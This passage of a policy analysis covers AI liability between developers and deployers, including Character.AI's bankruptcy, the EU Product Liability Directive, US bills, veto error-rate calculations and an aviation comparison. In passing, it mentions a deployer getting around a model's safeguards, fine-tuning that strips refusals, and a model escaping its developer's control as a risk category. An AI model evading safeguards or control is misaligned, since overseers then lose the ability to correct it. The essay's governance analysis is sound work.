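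Character.AI agreed in early 2026 to settle five cases, including Garcia's, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). Google joined the settlement, and the companies did not publish the terms, so outsiders don't know how they divided the cost. No jury decided whether Google had supplied a component. The order is one trial court's reading of Florida law and does not bind other courts, but it showed other plaintiffs how to plead a case against a firm further up the supply chain.

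### When the deployer runs out of money

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. It reported assets of $50 million to $100 million and debts of more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

The lawsuits probably weren't the main cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy, though its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", as CBS News reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites figures that 404 Media took from a court filing. The company spent $56.1 million on computing power from January through August, and by August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. To save money, it had stopped developing its own models and begun fine-tuning open-weight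 ones, so by the end it was deploying models that other firms had built.

A bankruptcy filing normally halts lawsuits against the company. Its money goes first to lenders with collateral, then to the costs of the bankruptcy. People with injury claims usually come later and share what is left with suppliers and other ordinary creditors.

Character asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A buyer on those terms gets the app without most of the old liabilities, and people with claims have to look to the sale money instead. Two bidders won the auction in December:

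- Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company that an investment fund set up in November, bid more than $32 million for the app, the brand and the models. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) gives the cash part as $24.7 million.
- Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of Character's intellectual property and for certain legal claims the company holds, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

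The sales still needed approval at a hearing on December 7 and 8, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*. They would bring in $44.7 million in cash, which is less than the company owes. Unless it has substantial other assets, some creditors will lose money. The filings Bot Mutiny reviewed do not explain how the court will treat the lawsuits.

A coalition of state attorneys general told the court on October 14 that any sale must deal with "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues" and reserved the right to object, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly users. A new owner free of the old claims might have less reason to fix the problems behind them, although it would be liable for any new harm.

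Bankruptcy generally protects the company that files but not its co-defendants. Google could pay almost any judgment, so the component theory becomes much more valuable to a family once the deployer is insolvent. Garcia's complaint alleged that the $2.7 billion deal in 2024 had left behind "a shell of a company". Two years after the deal, Character reported no more than $100 million in assets.

### The EU's new directive and California's AB 316

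The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It explicitly treats software as a product, including AI systems and programs that run in the cloud, so European plaintiffs won't have to argue that an app is a product. The directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, once member states have written it into national law.

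Suppose a Dutch company sells an app that helps people with diabetes plan their insulin doses. The app runs on an American developer's model through an API. The app recommends ten times the right dose, and a user ends up in hospital.

The Dutch company is liable as the manufacturer of the app. The American developer is liable as the manufacturer of a component if a defect in the model made the app defective. The patient can demand the full amount from either firm, and neither can avoid the claim by contract. The developer has a defence if the fault lay in the app's design or in the Dutch company's instructions, for instance if that company had set the model to accept any number the user typed.

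Whichever firm pays can then seek money from the other under national law. Lawyers call this recourse, and the contract between the firms matters at this stage. A small software supplier may get its customer to waive recourse in advance, but that exception will seldom matter for leading AI models because the supplier is usually the larger firm.

A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, then puts it back on the market, becomes liable as its manufacturer. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance or purpose in a way the original manufacturer had not foreseen and also creates or increases a hazard. This test suits AI better than the AI Act's computing threshold, because a little fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals could count as a substantial modification.

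A manufacturer also remains liable for defects caused by its updates, or by its failure to supply safety updates, while the product is under its control. A developer that hosts its model can therefore be liable for longer than one that publishes the weights and can no longer change them. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product, the injured person may be able to sue only that company.

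Patients like the one in the example will rarely be able to prove what went wrong inside a model. Courts can order firms to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. *Law at the Speed of AI* also cites a provision under which courts consider a product's ability to keep learning after release.

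The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of personal data. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so a job applicant whom a model unfairly rejects would have to claim under another law.

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, is much narrower. It bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The firm that built the model and the firm that shipped it can each still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, or that the other firm was at fault.

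### A worked example

To see why it matters which firm pays, suppose a product has a 3% chance of causing a $100 million harm, an expected loss of $3 million. The developer can lower the chance by one percentage point by spending $0.8 million on more thorough testing. The deployer can lower it by another point by spending $0.3 million on monitoring how people use the product. Each point avoids $1 million in expected harm, so both precautions are worth taking. Together they reduce the total cost from $3 million to $2.1 million, of which $1.1 million is for precautions and $1 million is expected harm.

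The table shows what happens if each firm considers only its own costs and the two make no deal. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Who is liable | Who takes care | Cost of care | Expected harm | Total | Harm left with victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nobody | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Developer alone | Developer | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Deployer alone | Deployer | 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0 |
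| Deployer alone, with $10 million in assets | Nobody | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

Making the deployer liable works better here because its precaution is cheaper, but only if it can pay for the harm. A deployer with $10 million in assets can lose no more than that, so cutting the risk by one percentage point saves it only $0.1 million, and it won't spend $0.3 million on the precaution. It would need more than $30 million in assets for the precaution to be worth the money.

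Two solvent firms can reach the best result, $2.1 million, by bargaining, whichever of them is liable. If the developer is liable, it can pay the deployer anything between $0.3 million and $1 million to monitor the product, and both gain. If the deployer is liable, it can pay the developer between $0.8 million and $1 million to test more. The second deal gives the firms only $0.2 million to share, so legal fees could easily prevent it.

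Bargaining doesn't help when a deployer with little money is the only firm liable. Together the two firms expect to lose only $0.3 million, and most of the harm falls on people who have no part in the negotiation. If the law instead made the developer pay whatever the deployer cannot, the developer would face up to $90 million of the loss. Taking its own precaution would then save it $0.9 million, more than the precaution costs, and it would also gain by paying the deployer to monitor.

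An indemnity gives the party that agrees to pay for the harm a reason to prevent it. If the developer is liable by law but a solvent deployer indemnifies it, the deployer takes care and the total cost is $2.3 million. If the developer indemnifies the deployer, the deployer has less reason to take care, and the total cost rises to $2.8 million. This is one reason for OpenAI to withdraw some of its protection from customers who switch off safety features. An indemnity from the deployer with $10 million is worth at most $10 million, even if the contract covers larger losses.

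The deals above assume that each firm can check whether the other is taking the care it is being paid to take. But a deployer might take the developer's money and never read the logs, without the developer knowing. Even an accident would be weak evidence of carelessness, since careful firms have accidents too.

No division of the loss between the two firms would make both careful in this case. The developer will test more only if it bears over 80% of the loss, because the extra testing costs $0.8 million and saves $1 million. The deployer will monitor only if it bears over 30%, and the two shares add up to more than 100%. To make both careful, either the firms must pay more than the harm in total, for instance through fines, or somebody must check their precautions directly.

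A negligence rule would lead both firms to take care if a court could reliably tell afterwards who had been careful, because each firm would risk paying the full $100 million for skipping its own precaution. But if an accident happened anyway, neither would be at fault and the victims would get nothing.

### Rules that bind only the deployer

A regulator can require precautions in advance instead of relying on lawsuits to encourage them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to show that such a rule can reduce safety if it is weak and binds only the downstream firm.

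In their model, a regulator first announces minimum safety levels. The developer and the deployer agree how to split the revenue. The developer then builds a model with safety level *b₀*, and the deployer raises it to a final level *b₁*. Either firm can walk away, in which case both get nothing. In the simplest version, their profits are:

- Developer: *δrb₁ − c₀b₀²*
- Deployer: *(1 − δ)rb₁ − c₁(b₁ − b₀)²*

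Here *δ* is the developer's share of the revenue, *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, and *c₀* and *c₁* set the cost of safety work. Costs rise with the square of the effort, so each extra unit of safety costs more than the last. The table applies these formulas with an equal revenue split and *r*, *c₀* and *c₁* all equal to 1.

| Minimum safety level | Developer's level, b₀ | Final level, b₁ | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
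|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the deployer | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 for the deployer | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the deployer | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With no rule, the firms reach a safety level of 0.50. When the deployer alone must reach 0.49, the developer realises it can stop investing, because the deployer will make the whole investment itself rather than abandon the product. Safety drops slightly, and the deployer loses nearly all its profit. With the same numbers, a minimum of 0.38 would reduce safety by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any revenue split in which both firms get a share, some weak rule of this kind reduces safety.

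A minimum above 0.50 cannot backfire in this way, but the developer still leaves most of the work to the deployer. A minimum that binds both firms can double the safety level and raise both firms' profits. Each firm wants the other to invest more, but without a binding rule neither can trust the other's promise to do so. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

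They also simulated 49,686 games in which firms invest in both safety and performance. Weak rules on the deployer backfired in these games too, and the rules that benefited both firms burdened them roughly equally.

The result is a good warning against regulating only deployers, but it rests on strong assumptions: that the regulator can measure safety and enforce the minimum perfectly, that customers pay more for safer products, and that harm to outsiders does not affect anyone's profits. The basic version also has only one deployer. A real developer with thousands of customers is very unlikely to stop its safety work because a standard applied to schools but not to banks. However, in an illustration with three deployers, the rule still lowered safety for two of them.

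Wang and colleagues argue for regulating how general-purpose models are used, because such models have no single purpose for a rule to address. They also want regulators to consider the whole chain behind each use. Their approach is compatible with the model's result as long as the developer has duties too. For example, a rule for medical chatbots that binds only the clinic would be risky.

### Proposals for changing who pays

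The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design or failure to warn. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. The bill would also bar developers from using contracts with deployers to limit their liability unreasonably. Its main weakness is that it gives an ordinary deployer little incentive to prevent harm, even though the deployer may be able to do so at the lowest cost. State negligence law would provide some of that incentive.

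The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). This is a sensible response to agents that act without close supervision, but it is hard to decide whose intention counts. If a deployer gives an agent a vague instruction and access to a company's payments, and the agent pays the wrong person, the developer and the deployer will each blame the other.

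Strict liability for all harm from an AI system would go further, since victims would not have to prove either carelessness or a defect. It would also encourage precautions that no court can observe, because a firm that pays for every accident has a reason to prevent accidents. *Law at the Speed of AI* objects that firms may not use AI agents at all if they can't manage or insure such a large exposure. Lawmakers would still have to choose which firm is strictly liable, and the worked example shows that this choice changes who takes care.

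Compulsory insurance addresses the problem of a deployer that cannot pay for the harm. In the example, the deployer with $10 million would have to buy $100 million of cover. An insurer that could check whether the deployer was monitoring would charge about $2 million if it was and $3 million if it wasn't, before adding the insurer's own costs. The deployer would then spend $0.3 million on monitoring to save about $1 million on the premium. If the insurer couldn't check, it would charge the same price either way, and the deployer would lose that incentive. Insurers also have little claims history for AI, and a flaw in one popular model could produce claims from thousands of customers in the same week. A small deployer may be unable to afford the premium, though in that case the expected harm from its product may exceed the product's value.

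Safe harbours protect a firm from some or all liability if it follows an approved standard. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a 2025 bill, would shield developers from certain lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, if the developers publish specified documentation. The professional would remain responsible for the advice. The bill would reward disclosure, which deployers need, but reading the documentation does not enable a doctor to repair the model.

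A broader safe harbour could require both precautions in the example and have auditors check them. This would achieve the $2.1 million result, but victims would bear the remaining $1 million of expected harm unless they had another source of compensation. Firms would also have no financial reason to exceed the standard, even if they discovered a danger its drafters had missed.

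## Who should be able to block a release?

Liability gives firms a reason to be careful, but unlike a right to block, it does not stop a release that a firm has decided to make. The developer or the deployer could hold that right, or they could share it through a joint board. An independent reviewer or the government could also hold it. These options would differ in what evidence informs the decision, how quickly it is made, and how it can go wrong.

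### Five designs

The table describes a plausible version of each design. The details would depend on the contract or the statute.

| Who can block | Trigger | Evidence needed | Speed | Appeal | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, by contract | The developer's staff decide | Usually a reasonable belief that the customer broke a rule | Minutes, if the developer runs the servers | Arbitration or court, after the block | The developer can't see the misuse, or another firm has the weights |
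| Deployer, for its own product | The deployer declines to launch or update | None, unless it promised to launch | Immediate | The developer can sue over a broken promise | The same model stays on sale everywhere else |
| Joint board | Either firm submits the model | Test results from both firms | Days or weeks | The two chief executives | A firm doesn't submit the model, or the members deadlock |
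| Independent reviewer | A scheduled evaluation, or a complaint | The reviewer's own tests | Days or weeks | A second reviewer or a regulator | The reviewer depends on the developer for fees and access |
| Government | An official issues an order | Whatever the statute requires | Hours in an emergency | Court | Too few experts, or a political motive |

A developer can withhold a model it has not yet supplied without giving a reason, unless it has promised to supply it. Stopping a model that a partner already runs is harder, because the partner has to cooperate. The contract needs to name who can order the partner to stop and how quickly it must obey.

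A deployer can nearly always decline to launch a product, but it has less control over updates, because the developer may change a hosted model while the product is on sale. A useful contract would let the deployer test each new version and stay on the old one for, say, 60 days. But some updates repair safety flaws, and a deployer that postponed an update like the classifier Anthropic added to Fable 5 in June would leave the flaw in its product.

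A joint board can combine what the two firms know, but only about models they submit to it. Microsoft very probably tested GPT-4 in India without waiting for the Deployment Safety Board. A stronger board would control something a release needs, such as a cryptographic key that unlocks the weights on the deployer's servers. It would also need a rule for ties, because if each firm appoints half the members and a release needs a majority, either firm can block it.

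Anthropic has proposed a system of independent reviewers in a confidential draft bill that Politico obtained in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the reviewers would register with the Commerce Department and periodically evaluate developers and their models. If they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, they would have to report it to the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the results. That condition is sensible but incomplete, because a developer that can choose its reviewer can hire a more lenient one the following year.

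Anthropic has also given outside evaluators, including METR, SecureBio and Accenture, "employee-like access" to its models, as CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports. They should find out more than evaluators without that access would, but nothing public suggests that they can stop a release.

The same draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. These limits would prevent most unjustified orders. On the public evidence, the flaw Amazon reported in Fable 5 would not have met the test, since several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. After June, Anthropic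 had an obvious interest in a high threshold. The drawback is that officials would have to wait until a danger was both imminent and very large, and a model's abilities are often uncertain until people have used it for a while.

### Anthropic's pause

In November 2026 Anthropic showed how much a developer can hold back on its own. Its chief executive disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed some launches. The reason, as quoted by CyberScoop, was that Anthropic's classifiers for detecting misuse were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

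Amazon, Google and Microsoft cannot sell a model that Anthropic has not supplied, so the decision bound all three without any of them having to agree or act. It probably didn't breach the kind of parity term the FTC staff described, because Anthropic's own customers were not getting the new models either. The three companies could keep selling the Claude models they already had.

In the same essay, Amodei announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% that morning. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that a listed company can announce a delay for safety without investors punishing it.

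Anthropic alone decides when the classifiers are good enough, so it could end the pause as easily as it began it. The pause also covers only Claude, so a customer who wants a more capable model can buy a rival's, often from the same cloud company. Amodei wants the law to close this gap by "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security improve to match, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

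### Should both firms have to agree?

The argument for requiring both firms' consent is that each may see a danger the other misses, as with the maths tutor for schools. Two cases support this to some extent. OpenAI reportedly foresaw the new Bing's bizarre answers, and Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards that pre-launch testing had apparently missed.

One objection is delay. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 ten weeks after Fable 5.1. If the developer and then the deployer had each taken four weeks to review it, the reviews would have taken eight of those ten weeks. The two firms could review it at the same time, but the deployer would then be testing a model that the developer was still changing.

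A second veto can also blur responsibility. Each firm may test less if it expects the other to check the model, and after an accident each can point out that the other approved the launch. The law could weaken this excuse by not treating the other firm's approval as a defence. Amodei similarly argues that compliance with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

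The most serious problem is that a firm could use its veto against a competitor. If Amazon could block Claude everywhere, it could raise a safety concern whenever a delay suited its own models, and outsiders would struggle to tell a pretext from a real worry. People questioned Amazon's motives in June even though it had no known veto. Requiring evidence would help, but a dispute over the evidence would also take time, and the firm may only want a delay.

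### Missed dangers and false alarms

A calculation shows the benefits and drawbacks of a second veto. Suppose 100 of 1,100 planned launches are dangerous and the rest are safe. The developer and the deployer each review every launch. Each fails to object to 20% of the dangerous launches and wrongly objects to 10% of the safe ones.

If the two firms' errors are independent, the chance that both miss the same danger is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The chance that at least one of them objects to a safe launch is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 19%. The table compares three rules, first with independent errors and then with a correlation of 0.5 between errors.

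| Rule | Missed dangers, independent | False alarms, independent | Missed dangers, correlated | False alarms, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm decides | 20 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Either can block | 4 | 190 | 12 | 145 |
| Both must object | 36 | 10 | 28 | 55 |

If the two firms' errors are independent, letting either firm block a launch stops 16 more dangerous launches than letting one firm decide, but it also blocks 90 more safe ones. The second veto is therefore worth having if a missed danger does more than about 5.6 times as much harm as a false alarm (90 ÷ 16). The two firms could reserve the double veto for severe dangers that easily pass this threshold, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and let the deployer decide the rest, such as a shopping assistant that sometimes recommends the wrong shoes.

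When firms rely on the same tests or make the same assumptions, their errors are correlated. If each firm makes an error with probability *p* and the correlation is 0.5, the chance that both make it is *p² + 0.5p(1 − p)*. For missed dangers, that chance is 12%, three times the figure for independent errors. The second veto then stops only 8 more dangerous launches and blocks 45 more safe ones. Both numbers are half what they would be with independent errors, so the break-even point is the same. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the second veto would have no effect.

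Real partners may do worse than this. Microsoft presumably relies on OpenAI's tests of whether a model can help with weapons, so the two firms would tend to miss the same dangers. Their false alarms might have little in common, since one could come from a cautious lawyer at Microsoft and another from a badly designed test at OpenAI. Suppose the two firms' missed dangers have a correlation of 0.75 and their false alarms have none. The second veto then stops only 4 more dangerous launches but still blocks 90 more safe ones, so a missed danger would have to do more than 22 times as much harm as a false alarm to justify the veto. A deployer's veto is far more useful if the deployer runs tests the developer has not run, for example on what its own users do with the product.

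Each additional firm with a veto also makes it more likely that a safe model will be blocked. If Anthropic and its three cloud partners could each block a model everywhere, and their errors were independent, they would block 34% of safe models. That is a good reason to limit a deployer's veto to its own product. This limit also removes most of the temptation to use the veto against a competitor, because if Amazon used its veto, it would lose Claude on Bedrock while Google kept selling it.

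A quick appeal would reduce false alarms but let more dangerous launches through. Suppose that whenever either firm objects, an independent reviewer decides. The reviewer has the same error rates as the firms, but its errors are unrelated to theirs. If the firms' errors are also unrelated to each other, the reviewer would clear 171 of the 190 safe launches they had stopped, leaving 19 false alarms. It would also clear about 19 of the 96 dangerous launches they had stopped, bringing missed dangers to about 23, slightly more than if one firm had decided alone. So the reviewer has to be more accurate than the firms, or keep a launch on hold until it sees strong evidence that the launch is safe.

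These error rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The calculation also assumes that the firms are honest and that a second veto does not make either of them careless.

### Blocking powers in three bills

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three substantial bills on frontier AI, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models.

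| Bill | Power to block | Who tests the model | Acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Commerce may suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk (July version) | Independent organisations | The developer |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Nobody may release an advanced model without approval | Independent organisations | Apparently the developer |
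| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer) | Commerce may block a model it finds unacceptably dangerous, and may issue emergency orders | Government evaluators inside the companies | The developer |

The FRONTIER Act requires the least of developers in ordinary times, since it sets no binding federal safety standards. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), which describes the July version, the Commerce Secretary needs a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk before suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use, but can issue a provisional order sooner on a preliminary determination. The written finding would be an improvement on June 2026, when Commerce restricted Fable 5 without explaining why. The agency would also need fewer staff than if officials had to approve every release.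 But it would act late, and without a federal standard, officials and developers would have to argue in the middle of an emergency about what counts as catastrophic.

The MONITOR Act would reverse the default by barring developers from releasing an advanced model without permission. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A formal system could at least give developers published criteria and a record of decisions to challenge. Its weakness is that a shortage of staff would delay releases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a similar proposal, arguing that such a requirement has force only if CAISI, the government's testing centre, can keep pace with every frontier release. It adds that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing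 could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

The SAFE AI Act would extend that approach to testing by having government evaluators test models before a company used them internally as well as before it released them. Models would have to meet standards set by the government, and CAISI could also require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. The draft's sponsors say it would provide due process and "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

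Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills, but they point out that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Emergency orders would be available almost immediately. Until the other measures start, the Secretary could halt models without most of the testing meant to show which ones should be halted. The draft would also make developers liable for some of their models' actions, which would give them a reason to hold back a model before an official has to halt it.

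All three bills seem to aim their blocking powers at the developer. For hosted models this is efficient, because one order can reach every customer. In June, Commerce wrote only to Anthropic, and Fable disappeared from Bedrock the same day. It works less well in two situations:

- A licensee holds the weights. If Commerce told OpenAI to suspend a model, Microsoft might still be able to run its own copy on Azure. OpenAI could ask it to stop, but whether Microsoft had to comply would depend on their private contract or on a second order.
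- The deployer created the danger. If one company connects a sound model to a power station's controls and removes the filters, an order suspending the model for everyone would be far too broad.

A law could cover both cases by letting the regulator order any firm that runs a covered model to stop a particular use of it. Another bill may already partly do this by letting the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. A deployer's product is a system, so the power might cover it, depending on the bill's definitions. But a wider power would expose more firms to mistaken or politically motivated orders. For example, a hospital using a model to read scans could lose it overnight because of something another customer did. Orders against deployers should therefore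 be narrow, expire unless the regulator renews them, and allow a fast appeal.

### Grounding an aircraft

Aviation has long divided this kind of authority among the manufacturer, the airline and the regulator. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an airliner's design, and it also has to certify each aircraft and the airline that flies it. Any of the three parties can then act if something goes wrong:

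- The manufacturer can stop deliveries and advise airlines not to fly. In February 2021, after an engine failed over Denver, Boeing recommended that airlines suspend flights of 777s with the same type of engine.
- The airline can ground its own fleet. Alaska Airlines did so on the night of January 5, 2024, hours after a panel blew out of one of its Boeing 737 MAX 9s.
- The regulator can ground a type of aircraft throughout the country. The FAA grounded 171 MAX 9s the next day.

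Aviation roughly follows the "either can block" rule, but each party can block only what it controls. Alaska Airlines could ground its own aircraft without Boeing's permission, but not another airline's. Manufacturers and airlines must also report certain failures to the FAA, whereas the state AI laws would not have required Amazon to report the flaw in Fable.

Aviation also provides an example of correlated errors. Two Boeing 737 MAX 8s crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. A House committee found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about MCAS from the FAA, airlines and pilots. Boeing employees had also done part of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. In principle, Boeing, the FAA and the airlines could each have kept the aircraft on the ground, but the FAA and the airlines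 depended on information from Boeing. The FAA would face much the same problem if it had to judge an AI model from the developer's own test results.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. A crash kills an airline's own passengers, so the airline has a strong reason to stop flying when in doubt. Much of the harm from a misused model falls on people who have never bought anything from the developer or the deployer. Airlines don't build rival airliners, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft all build rival models. The FAA can take years to certify a new airliner, whereas Anthropic released three versions of Fable in five months. A major change to a certified aircraft also needs the FAA's approval, but a company can usually fine-tune a model to remove its refusals without anyone's approval.

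The comparison with aviation fails most clearly for open weights. Every airliner has a registration number and needs an airport, so the FAA can find and ground all of them. Nobody has a list of the computers that hold a copy of gpt-oss, so no order could halt them all. A regulator could still order the large hosts to stop offering an open model, which would keep most businesses from using one as big as Kimi K3. The law would have to bind hosts as well as developers, particularly when the developer is in China.

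For an open-weight model, an emergency power like the one in the FRONTIER Act would mostly come too late. Approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, would come in time if the developer were subject to American law. Once the weights are published, nobody can correct a missed danger by withdrawing the model, whereas a developer that waits a month because of a false alarm can still publish. This favours letting more than one party block publication, even at error rates that would make a second veto not worthwhile for a hosted model.
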